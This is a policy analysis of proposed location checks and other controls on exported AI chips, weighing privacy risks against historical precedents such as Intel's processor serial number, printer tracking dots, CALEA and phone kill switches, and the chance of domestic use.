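| | Exported data-centre chips | General-purpose hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | AI chips above a performance line, and servers that contain them | Any PC, workstation or gaming card |
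| Number | Perhaps millions, mostly in large groups | Hundreds of millions, mostly owned one at a time |
| Owners | Cloud companies, AI laboratories, universities | Anyone, including private individuals |
| Precision | Enough to rule out a forbidden country | Depends on the aim; could be enough to find a house |
| Frequency | Weekly would probably do | Possibly every time the device goes online |
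| Trigger | Export, re-export or transfer abroad | Manufacture, first use or a software update |
| Who keeps the records | BIS, the chip's maker or a certified third party | Probably the maker or a software company |
| Can the owner remove it? | Yes, if it is a separate program and no rule or contract requires it; not if it is in firmware | The same, but few owners would know how to check |

Tracking general-purpose hardware such as laptops would create a privacy problem that tracking exported data-centre chips mostly avoids, even if both systems collected the same kind of record. A laptop usually goes where its owner goes, while a server's location reveals little about any particular person.

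Tracking exported data-centre chips would probably require a different method from tracking general-purpose hardware. Satellite positioning can locate laptops and phones, but AI chips need a timed ping, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which a seller of location checks co-wrote. Pings would work less well on home computers, so a network of landmark servers built for data centres would be a poor way to find gamers. If a slow broadband line added 10 milliseconds to the round trip, the computer's possible distance from a landmark server would grow by 1,000 km at fibre speed.

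The chip fingerprints that Tee and Happel and Alpay and Alpay tested would be easier to extend to ordinary computers.

### How export rules measure performance

The export rules separate advanced chips from ordinary ones mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it as

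TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can do each second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the formula is the same as

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, and the formula cancels this out. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a score of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest score counts.

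Nvidia's advertised speeds often assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. This doubles the figure, but the export rules don't count the gain, so figures that assume sparsity have to be halved. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published figures for the H200, a data-centre chip, and the GeForce RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card.

| | H200 | RTX 5090 |
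|---|---|---|
| Advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second | 3,958 at 8 bits | 3,352 at 4 bits |
| Speed without sparsity | 1,979 | 1,676 |
| Bit length | 8 | 4 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 6,704 |
| Compared with the 4,800 threshold | 3.3 times | 1.4 times |

So the gaming card is also above the threshold. BIS has a second test for smaller chips, which covers any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. Without it, a company could get around the threshold by buying a larger number of small, efficient chips.

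Total processing performance (TPP) leaves out the speed of a chip's memory and of its connections to other chips, both of which matter when thousands of chips train one model. The RTX 5090's TPP is 42% of the H200's, but it would be less than 42% as useful for that kind of training.

### Why a fixed threshold catches more ordinary hardware

The threshold stays at 4,800 while chips keep getting faster. Suppose a mid-range gaming card scores 2,000 today and each year's model is 25% faster. The model sold four years from now would score about 4,880, so a type of card not considered advanced today would exceed the threshold.

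This has already happened to some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most computers. CSET checked more than 900 products against the rules and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to need an expedited licence for China, while three Tachyum CPUs might have needed a full one. CSET thinks BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs, but these ones had circuits for AI arithmetic. The version of the Chip Security Act in Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the defence bill excludes CPUs, so they would not need location checks even if they needed a licence.

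Regulators can update a measure, but they may take a long time. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes how the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, replaced a formula for computers that had been in use for more than a decade, along with the control levels based on it.

BIS has recently added higher thresholds for particular purposes without changing the basic one. For example, BIS (2026) reserves its case-by-case review of sales to China for chips that score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed, such as the H200. Since January 2026, Customs and Border Protection has also used the score, together with memory speed, to decide which chips are subject to a US import tariff. The tariff's score range is 14,000 to 17,500, which includes the H200. A tracking threshold could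 just as easily apply to chips in the US, because the formula doesn't depend on a chip's location.

### What does "designed or marketed" for data centres protect?

Most gaming cards fall outside the rules because they were not designed or marketed for data centres. Under the export rules, such a card is outside the controlled category if it scores below 4,800. A faster one, such as the RTX 5090, is inside it but may qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission to export without an individual licence. The Act's June text goes further and excludes consumer products of any speed.

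This protects a gamer in Osaka much better than a performance threshold alone would. But it depends on the maker's intentions and advertising, not on what the buyer does with the card. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* cites news reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with more memory or a different shape to make them work better for AI or in data centres.

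IAPS still advised BIS to keep the test for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It wanted BIS to replace the test eventually, and manufacturers to make gaming cards easier to distinguish from data-centre chips. Making the hardware easier to distinguish would also be good for privacy, since an inspector could tell the two apart by looking at it.

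Another IAPS suggestion could have the opposite effect. IAPS wanted manufacturers to void the warranty on gaming cards they suspect are being used in data centres in countries of concern, and to refuse software updates to the users. Manufacturers could act on tips and repair requests, but to enforce this widely they would need to know where gaming cards are and how people use them.

The security case for tracking gaming cards is fairly weak, because a government would have to monitor a huge number of private owners to prevent a fairly small addition to China's computing power. IAPS estimated that Chinese buyers could obtain millions of the cards this decade, each for less than a tenth of the price of a data-centre GPU. But it expected data-centre GPUs to be about three times faster than gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. Even a determined stockpiling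 effort would probably give China a fifth or less of the computing power it could get from its own AI chips.

BIS already puts the burden of proof on chip factories and packaging companies that export certain advanced chips. They must presume that the chips are for data centres unless they have approved evidence to the contrary, such as a specification from a trusted designer or a transistor count below 30 billion. This makes sense for a factory that might be working for a front company. If regulators applied the same presumption to people who sell used computers, many of them would have to prove that ordinary hardware was not meant for data centres.

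### Workstations, universities, small clouds and used chips

Workstations are the hardest products to classify. Nvidia sells its RTX PRO 6000 in workstation and server editions, so two cards with the same kind of processor can be marketed differently. An engineering firm abroad that bought the workstation edition would have a good argument that the Act didn't cover the card, but it might face location checks if it bought the server edition for use in the same office.

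The rules for a university cluster depend on the product and the country. Suppose a university in São Paulo buys 16 H200s. It needs a licence under the November 2026 rule, which includes Brazil, and the Act would cover its chips because the June text sets no minimum number. If it bought 38 RTX 5090s instead, the Act would not apply, even though the total TPP would be about the same. A university in Ohio could buy either set of chips without a safeguard from an American seller.

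An exemption for small buyers would help. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included one that would have let limited amounts of computing power go to any country not under an arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Commerce could still create a similar exemption under the Act, since it could set different requirements for different companies. But smugglers could then split one large order among many small buyers.

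The November rule does set a minimum for cloud companies with Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster explain that the licence requirement applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, gives those customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total, which takes 758 H200s. A cloud company with 500 H200s stays below that minimum, whoever its customers are, unless its data centres are linked to others. If it is in Malaysia, it might still need a licence to buy the chips because of its location.

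Used chips are a difficult case because the law may first apply to them years after manufacture. If a company in Ohio retires 2,000 H200s in 2029 and a broker buys them to sell in Osaka, the Act would require a safeguard at export, even though the chips had never needed one before. The broker could arrange inspections in Osaka or try to add a location check, though adding one might be impossible without Nvidia's help.

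If a start-up in Texas later bought some of those chips from Osaka, they might arrive with a working location check, even though the Act was never meant to apply to the start-up. The June text doesn't require anyone to switch off the check when a chip returns to the United States, delete the chip from the register or tell the new owner about the check or the register entry.

### One chip for every market

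Nvidia sells the same data-centre chips in the United States and abroad. It may not know where a chip will end up when it makes it, because companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into servers and sell those. The 2025 bill, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would have required chips to be "outfitted" with location verification before export. The easiest way for a manufacturer to comply would be to put the function in every chip. American owners would then have it too, even though the law would apply only to exports.

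Nvidia's AI chips already have some of the functions needed for location tracking. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, relaying a Reuters report, says that Nvidia's location software relies on the chips' "confidential computing capabilities," a security feature that American customers also receive.

The U.S. House of Representatives amendment of June 2026 could encourage manufacturers to put chip security mechanisms in all their chips, even though the Act would require them only on exports. Commerce would have to develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of the mechanisms and report any recommendations for letting chips that have them go to more countries. A manufacturer that wanted the freedom to ship any chip anywhere would then have a good reason to include the mechanism in every chip.

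Manufacturers can make different versions of a chip for different markets. According to CSET, Nvidia created the H20 and the RTX 4090D gaming card by disabling parts of existing designs. CSET also says Intel turned off one feature of its 2021 Alder Lake processors, at first with low-level software and later by physically fusing it off. An American owner who wanted to be sure that a location check was gone would prefer the fuse, because software can turn a disabled feature back on and a blown fuse is permanent.

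Nvidia could sign two versions of its firmware, one with the location check for exported chips and one without it for chips sold in the United States. American owners could use attestation to confirm which version their chips were running. Nvidia would have to test and fix both versions, and a security fix might reach one later than the other. If the same key signed both, American chips would still accept the export version. Separate keys would prevent that, but a used American chip then couldn't run the export version, so exporting it would require some other safeguard, such as an audit.

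A location check in a separate program, like Fleet Intelligence, would be simpler. Exporters could install it only on servers going abroad, so nobody would need a second version of the firmware. A smuggler could also delete it more easily, though inspectors could investigate any chip that suddenly stopped responding.

Every chip could ship with the check switched off, and the exporter could activate it by sending a signed message. This suits manufacturers that don't know a chip's destination, and it works for used chips. But it protects American owners the least, because whoever holds the activation key could send the same message to chips in the United States. Requiring a person to flip a switch on each server would make it much harder to activate a million chips at once. A fuse that let American buyers permanently disable the function would be safer still, although it might lower the chip's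 resale value abroad.

Physical inspections add nothing to the chip, so they are the surest way to keep the tracking of exported data-centre chips from spreading to general-purpose hardware. Inspectors also don't have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre in Johor should hold 5,000 chips and 5% of them are missing. If inspectors ask to see 59 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^59). However, CSET finds that pings scale better to large numbers of chips, and an inspection can't show what happens after the inspectors leave.

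The difficulty and expense of inspections also protect American owners. To extend inspections to data centres in Ohio, the government would need more inspectors, a larger budget and legal authority to enter the buildings, all of which would attract attention. If every chip already contained a location check, extending it to those data centres might take only a new rule and a software update.

CSET suggests that regulators first let each responsible company choose its own method, then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. This is sensible for testing the technology, but companies would probably choose the cheapest option, which could well be one firmware version for every market. Commerce could avoid this by requiring, from the start of the trial, that chips sold in the United States come without the check or with a way to remove it.

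Tracking only exported chips would leave a gap for smugglers. If someone bought servers in California and secretly shipped them to China, the chips would have no location check, and inspectors abroad would not know to look for them. Prosecutors have already brought cases over servers that allegedly left the United States illegally. Sellers could reduce the gap by checking large American buyers more carefully, which would be less intrusive than tracking every chip sold in the United States but would probably miss some smugglers.

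## Have earlier built-in identifiers and controls been put to new uses?

Some have, but not all. The clearest case is a US law that required telephone companies to keep their networks ready for wiretaps. Regulators later extended it to internet providers. Intel, however, stopped putting serial numbers in its processors before anyone had found much use for them. There also appears to be no public record of a government using anti-theft switches to disable people's phones, although critics feared this would happen.

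### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999 Intel, which then made about 85% of the world's computer processors, said that every Pentium III would contain a unique serial number. Its stated aims were safer online shopping and less software piracy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Intel retreats on IDs for chips*. Intel also told companies that the number would help them keep track of their computers.

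Privacy groups feared that websites would use the identifier built into Intel's chip to track people across the internet. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared it to a Social Security number in *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*. Several groups called for a boycott, and one prepared to ask the Federal Trade Commission to recall the chip. Intel responded by changing the feature to stay off unless the user turned it on, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New computer chip*. Intel later agreed to work with computer makers to switch the feature off in the factory, Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reports.

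Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, argued that the number would not even achieve what Intel wanted. An identity card is useful only if a shopkeeper can check it for signs of forgery, but a website could not examine a processor, so it had to trust whatever number the customer's software sent. An AI chip's signed reply fixes this weakness, but it also makes the identifier more useful to anyone who wants it for another purpose.

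Public opposition clearly changed the feature's default setting, but its part in Intel's decision to drop it is less certain. In April 2000 an anonymous Intel source said the next processor would not have the number because the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep" (McCullagh, *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, 2000). When The Register asked whether privacy groups had forced the change, Intel officially said no, though a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity" (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000). He also said security companies had not adopted the number. Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

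Intel gave up a feature that few customers wanted. The protests may have contributed to the low demand, since software companies had little reason to rely on a number they could not read on most computers.

Intel later put a different serial number, the PPIN, in its server processors. In January 2022, Intel engineer Tony Luck proposed making it easier to read in Linux so that companies with many servers could use it for inventory. Luck said, as reassurance, that Intel enabled the number only on server chips. Petkov (2022), in *x86/sysfs*, answered that this "can easily change in the future". They eventually agreed that only administrators should be able to read the number by default (Luck, 2022, *PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates*).

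According to Lenovo, the PPIN is on by default on some servers, and the setting that controls it is hidden. Lenovo explains how to read the number in its guide to Intel On Demand, the paid-unlocking scheme. This suggests that an inventory number now also helps with licensing, which would be a modest new use. The PPIN did not provoke protests like those of 1999, probably because its users are companies with server rooms, the same kind of customer that most AI chips go to.

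### Tracking dots on printed pages

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots less than a millimetre wide to every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, worked out how to read the pattern on one line of Xerox printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the pattern recorded the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The US Secret Service acknowledged a deal with selected manufacturers to help it trace forged money. According to *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mostly on government documents, about twenty governments worked with the industry on the system without any public discussion.

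The dots do not contain anyone's name, so an investigator has to match the serial number to sales records. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that this could lead to the address where the printer was delivered. Sales records could therefore serve as a register of owners.

EFF decoded the printer identifier code, which Xerox had said only the Secret Service could read, with a staff technologist, an intern, two volunteers and test pages mailed in by supporters. The Secret Service said it used the dots only in counterfeiting cases, but EFF warned that governments could also use them to identify people who print flyers criticising the government, according to *Advocates crack printer identifier code* (2005).

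A leak in 2017 came close to that scenario. The news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret National Security Agency (NSA) report that a contractor, Reality Winner, had printed and mailed to it. Outside researchers read the dots on the published pages and found the printer's serial number and the minute of printing. But according to the FBI's affidavit, Winner was identified through the NSA's own logs, which showed that six people had printed the report and only one of them had emailed the news site from a work computer. The dots could have helped expose her, but the case does not show that investigators needed or used them.

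Printers still add tracking codes to the pages they print. By 2017 EFF had stopped updating its list of affected printers because it believed that all recent commercial models printed some kind of tracking code, according to gHacks' *Color Laser Printers and Tracking Dots*. Most printer buyers have never heard of the dots, and those who have would struggle to find a model without a code, whereas Intel's critics could recommend a rival's processor.

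### Wiretap access, from telephones to broadband

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires telecommunications companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept a customer's calls. In September 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the compliance deadline to June 2000 because companies could not get the necessary equipment, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

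In March 2004 a group of law-enforcement agencies asked the FCC to apply the Act to newer services. The FCC agreed in August 2005, reasoning that broadband and some internet phone services could replace the telephone and dial-up services that wiretap rules already covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The vote was unanimous, but one commissioner worried that some might not think the law allowed the extension, according to InternetNews' *FCC CALEA Order Challenges Continue*.

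The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, upheld the order by a 2–1 vote. The result surprised some observers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006). Judge Harry Edwards wrote in dissent that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". Senator Patrick Leahy, the Act's main sponsor, said the ruling went against Congress's intent, Yost of the Associated Press reported. Providers had until 14 May 2007 to comply, according to K&L Gates' *D.C. Circuit Upholds Extension of CALEA to VoIP and Broadband Providers* (2006).

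The law's official purpose did not change, and police still needed legal authority to listen. The FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, said the ruling would help court-ordered surveillance keep pace with technology. That is a reasonable defence, because a wiretap law limited to telephones would lose its effect as people moved their calls to the internet. But the extension covered companies and customers that the law's sponsor had not meant to include. The FCC made the change and two judges upheld it, without a new vote in Congress. The extension did have limits, since the court accepted that the Act does not apply to private networks, including those of many universities and corporations.

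Hackers have reportedly found their own use for the wiretap systems too, in the Salt Typhoon campaign.

### Phone kill switches in California

California's 2014 law requires every smartphone made since July 2015 and sold in the state to have a function that can make it useless to a thief. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *Section 22761* (2017), the phone must prompt its owner to enable the function during setup. The owner can turn the function off at any time, and can restore a locked phone after getting it back. A locked phone must still allow emergency calls.

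EFF (2014) opposed the bill in a letter to the state assembly. It argued that anti-theft tools already existed, that a mandate could block better ones, and that the bill did not make clear who could trigger the switch. It also warned that hackers or police might exploit the switch. EFF acknowledged that owners could opt out, but noted that people rarely change default settings. In an accompanying post on its website, EFF cited the shutdown of wireless service during the 2011 protests on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warned in Common Dreams (2014) that governments might use the switch to suppress protests.

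The law did restrict such use. An agency that wanted to use the switch to interrupt communications had to follow an existing law, which required a judge's order except in extreme emergencies. That law was due to expire in 2020. In 2017 California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) replaced it with more detailed rules that have no expiry date:

- A judge must find probable cause of unlawful use and a serious, immediate danger, and the interruption must be narrow and leave people other ways to communicate.
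- In an emergency that threatens life, an agency can act first, but must apply for an order within six hours if possible and within 24 at the latest.
- Anyone whose service the government has cut off can ask a court to restore it. This right was still in force in January 2026, according to the California Penal Code's *§ 11479*.

The legislature repealed and replaced the old section without updating the kill-switch law, which still referred to it. The new rules cover the interruption of a "communication service", so a lawyer could dispute whether they apply to locking a single handset.

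More than a decade later, no public record appears to exist of a government using the switch against a phone's owner. This is some evidence against EFF's fear, because protesters whose phones locked would probably have complained loudly. It is weaker evidence about individual cases, because courts can seal them. Governments also had an easier method, since the 2011 BART shutdown didn't require a switch in anyone's phone.

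The switch has worked against thieves. When looters took display iPhones from a Los Angeles Apple store in June 2025, the phones sounded an alarm and displayed a message saying they had been disabled and were being tracked, according to TechSpot's *Stolen iPhones disabled by Apple's anti-theft tech after Los Angeles looting*. The effect on theft overall is less clear. RCR Wireless News' *Does the kill switch work?* found that almost two years after Apple introduced its lock, iPhone thefts had fallen substantially in San Francisco and Oakland but stayed about the same in Austin and Seattle. One possible reason was that many owners had never turned the lock on.

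### Phone locks for unpaid loans

Lenders have adopted a similar power. XDA Developers found that Google's Device Lock Controller app, which lets a lender restrict a borrower's phone after missed payments, uses the same Android function that employers use to manage work phones. The American company PayJoy has licensed its own phone lock to lenders in more than 20 countries, according to Techdirt's *Undeletable Coercive Loan Apps First Hobble Then Shut Down Your Smartphone*. Google's app repurposes a tool for managing employees to help collect debts from the public. It does not confirm EFF's prediction, because it is unrelated to California's anti-theft switch.

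India's central bank first clamped down on the practice and then wrote rules for it. From January 2027, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) will let a bank lock a phone, tablet or laptop only if the bank's own loan paid for it and the contract clearly allows it. The bank must give notice and wait until the borrower is 30 days late, and can impose the full restrictions only after 60 days. Incoming calls, text messages and emergency functions must always work. The bank must lift the restrictions within an hour of payment and give up its control permanently once the borrower repays the loan.

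A bank that wrongly locks a device must pay 250 rupees an hour, up to the amount of the loan, so a ten-day mistake could cost it 60,000 rupees. Burga's draft export rule for AI chips does not include a similar payment requirement.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. The company said it wanted gaming cards to reach gamers, and it offered miners a separate line of products. Later that year it added the limiter to new versions of several faster cards, but said it would not slow down cards it had already sold.

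Within weeks of introducing the limiter, Nvidia accidentally removed it from the RTX 3060 in a test version of its driver, the software that operates the card. In early 2022, hackers who had stolen Nvidia's data demanded that the company drop the limiter altogether, and by May the mining company NiceHash had software that fully unlocked most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia soon removed the limit in a driver update.

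Nvidia is not known to have used the limiter against other kinds of work. But the company was able to recognise a lawful activity on privately owned computers and slow it down without a law or the individual owners' agreement. A limiter aimed at AI training would work on the same principle, although training is harder to recognise than Ethereum mining, which repeats one known calculation.

### What seems to have mattered?

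| | On by default? | Link to a person or company | Legal limit on purpose | Could the owner turn it off? | New use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel serial number | Off after protests | Lasting number; no central register | None specific | Yes | None known before Intel dropped it |
| Printer dots | Yes | Lasting number, plus sales records | None specific; an official assurance | No | Outsiders read them; no proven new official use |
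| CALEA | Yes | Customer accounts | Yes | No | Extended to broadband and internet calls |
| California phone switch | Owner invited to enable it | Usually the owner's account | Yes | Yes | No public record of government use |
| Mining limiter | Yes | None needed | None specific | No | None known |

Letting owners turn a feature off looks like the best protection. Outsiders could not count on finding Intel's number or the phone switch in every device. But this protection is the hardest to offer on an exported AI chip, because a smuggler would turn the feature off.

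Legal limits on a control's purpose help, but they don't prevent its extension to more technologies. CALEA restricted when police could listen, but the FCC expanded the list of networks that had to support wiretaps. A law on chips would need to limit both the reasons for a check and the products it covers. Huizenga's June 2026 text limits the products fairly well, but it is weaker on later uses of the records.

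A lasting identifier reveals far more once someone can link it to a buyer. Investigators tracing printers had to piece that link together from business files. The register that the Chip Security Act would allow could include it from the start.

Whether a feature is on by default seems to matter less by itself. The mining limiter was always on but was never used to limit other work, and Intel's critics still wanted the serial number removed after the company had switched it off. Publicity may matter more. Intel announced its serial number before selling the chip and faced a boycott within weeks, whereas printers had been putting tracking dots on people's pages for years before EFF decoded them.

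### How much can five cases prove?

Five cases can show that repurposing happens and is not inevitable, but not how often it happens. Even if they were a random sample, one clear example in five would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of below 1% to about 72%.

These cases are also far from a random sample. People remember these features because they argued about them, so the list leaves out many serial numbers that never caused trouble. It also leaves out some famous examples of repurposing, such as the Social Security number, to which Steinhardt compared Intel's serial number. The US government introduced Social Security numbers in the 1930s to record workers' earnings, and banks and many other organisations now use them to identify people. Adding or removing a few cases could make the record look much better or much worse.

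The count also depends on how "new use" is defined. If it requires a new purpose, CALEA could be excluded, because its purpose was still lawful surveillance, and none of the five would then be a clear case. Finding no new use is also stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Intel's number lasted only about a year, which gave people little time to find a new use for it, and secret uses of the printer dots might never have become public.

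### Which cases are closest to AI chips?

A mandatory location check would most resemble CALEA. In both cases, the law requires companies to maintain a technical capability for the government's benefit, and an agency decides many of the details. The Chip Security Act's definition also covers "functionally equivalent" products, which could encourage the kind of reasoning the FCC used when it treated broadband as a replacement for the telephone. But a chip's location is much less sensitive than a phone call.

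Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is more like the printer dots. In both cases, the supplier adds the function, customers have few alternatives, and the supplier's records connect each device to a buyer. But Nvidia announced its requirement and published the agent's code, so customers who object know what it involves.

An expiring licence for AI chips would most resemble the lenders' phone locks, because both can be used against the person who has the device. The lender has a stronger claim in one respect, since the borrower still owes money for the phone and regains full control after paying. The owner of an AI chip would still need permission to use it after paying in full.

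Anti-theft functions on phones, which supporters of built-in controls often cite, are the least comparable example because the phone's owner controls them.

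## Could these mechanisms be turned on users inside the United States?

They could, but some much more easily than others. The federal government could compile a register of the country's large AI clusters without changing any chips, and in 2023 it ordered companies to report much of what such a register would contain. Remotely disabling one American company's chips would be much harder, because it would require firmware that Nvidia says its chips do not have, probably a new law, and some cooperation from the chips' owner.

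### The argument in four steps

The fear that export tools will come home depends on four claims:

1. Chips in the United States contain the function, or could receive it through an update.
2. Someone other than the owner can activate it.
3. A legal power or commercial pressure supports activation.
4. No safeguard stops it.

The first claim is already partly true, because recent Nvidia chips owned by Americans contain the secret keys that a location check needs, and their owners can install Fleet Intelligence. Nobody has shown that the chips contain an off switch.

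The second claim is weaker. Nvidia can sign new firmware, but a data centre's owner normally decides when to install it, and Fleet Intelligence runs only where a customer has set it up. No US agency is known to hold a key that would let it activate anything without Nvidia.

No federal law appears to require a location check, a usage log or an off-switch on an AI chip that stays in the United States. Commercial pressure is easier to imagine, because Nvidia needs export licences from the same department that would run a tracking scheme. Officials could ask the company to include these features in domestic chips without writing a rule, though there is no public evidence that they have.

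The U.S. House amendment of June 2026 states, as a safeguard, only that the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to regulate chips in the United States. The Constitution offers stronger safeguards, but they protect a person's laptop much better than a company's servers.

All four claims have to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each claim has a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it have come true, the chance of all four is 0.6^4, or about 13%. If manufacturers then built the function into every chip, the first claim would be certain and the total would rise to about 22%. These figures are invented, and they probably understate the increase, because a function that already works in every chip would also make it easier to pass a law that used it.

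### What supporters have proposed beyond exports

Some supporters have themselves described wider uses for these mechanisms. In its 2024 paper, IAPS suggested that once chips had the necessary mechanisms, regulators might later remotely lock those that were in restricted places or "misbehaving", or throttle some of their functions. "Misbehaving" could cover much more than smuggling. IAPS also said regulators could trace stolen or missing chips "either domestically or internationally". As an example of why regulators might look for large clusters, it cited the reporting rule in the 2023 executive order, which applied to clusters in the United States.

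IAPS presented these as possibilities. It thought only the narrow version, which shows that a chip is not in a forbidden country, was worth adding as soon as possible. It said that locating chips for the other purposes raised unsolved problems. It imagined throttling as a temporary step until the owner showed that the work was legitimate. It also hoped that better tracking would reduce the need for export bans on whole countries.

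An international agreement between the United States and China would have to cover American data centres, because neither government would accept checks that applied only to itself. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. They add that many of the same methods would work for domestic regulation. They also say that new training methods might let several sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out one large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones.

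Baker and colleagues set a firmer limit by designing their scheme for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that smaller users can be left alone. A hospital with 16 chips would fall well below that threshold. But the scheme also has to confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips, which seems hard to do without keeping some record of chips outside the declared sites.

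These researchers want such mechanisms because they fear that advanced AI could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, or could escape human control. Even a company or country that wants to be careful may cut corners if it thinks its rivals will, and whoever broke a rule that nobody could check would gain an advantage. Baker and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies have already fallen short of their own promises to invest in safety.

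If the danger is as great as Baker and colleagues believe, monitoring the biggest data centres is a modest burden. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will see a permanent inspection system with little benefit, and better engineering won't settle that disagreement. Baker and colleagues also take abuse seriously, warning that verification without restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and "centralize information and power". They want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

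These plans show that some of the people who design such mechanisms also want them used inside the United States, for reasons they state openly. But the Chip Security Act is about exports, and it would be unfair to attribute the plans to everyone who supports it.

Members of Congress have also proposed using export-control categories to decide which chips to monitor inside the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, proposed by a bipartisan group of five senators, would have created an AI safety office within the Commerce Department. It defined the chips subject to oversight by their export-control numbers, including 3A090 and 4A090, the two main categories in the Chip Security Act. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

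### Which domestic powers are in force?

Of the five measures in the table, only the export rule is in force.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order on AI | Reports on large training runs and clusters | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Customer-identity rule for cloud companies | Who their foreign customers are | BIS proposed it in January 2024 but does not appear to have made it final |
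| Remote-access rule | Exported chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | New data centres, with public reports on existing ones | A bill, introduced in March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI systems | A bill, introduced in September 2026 |

The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Any company with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report the cluster's location and computing power. Reaching that threshold would take about 50,500 Nvidia H200s, based on their 8-bit speed. Critics argued that Congress had meant the law for emergencies and military supplies, and that using it for routine oversight of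 AI stretched its purpose. No court appears to have ruled on this before the order ended. A later president could try to impose the requirement again without a vote in Congress, as long as the relevant part of the Act was still in force. Congress has to renew that part periodically.

The proposed customer-identity rule would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of those who trained powerful models. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so American customers would have faced some questions too.

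Of existing rules, the November 2026 rule comes closest to controlling what people do with chips after buying them. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round export limits by renting computers in third countries. Morrison Foerster explain that it can apply to a later re-export or transfer even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

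The rule's licence requirement does not cover a data centre in Ohio that buys its chips from an American seller, because that purchase is not an export. But BIS has now accepted the principle that a chip's customers matter as well as its location. If Congress applied it at home, American cloud companies would need to know who ultimately controlled each large customer. They could do most of this from their own accounts, without relying on the chips.

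The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would greatly increase the demand for monitoring. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the act would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter. At the speed Shavit assumed for an H100, a cluster of 1,000 chips would reach that limit in 116 days, so the law would apply to many companies besides the largest.

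Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says a new agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligent ones. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary does not mention location checks, usage logs or off-switches on chips. Still, the agency would want to know what each cluster was training, and usage logging would be an obvious way to find out.

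Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would outlaw even possessing a system with any one of six traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. A ban on possession is much harder to police than a ban on sale, because the offence can take place entirely inside a private building.

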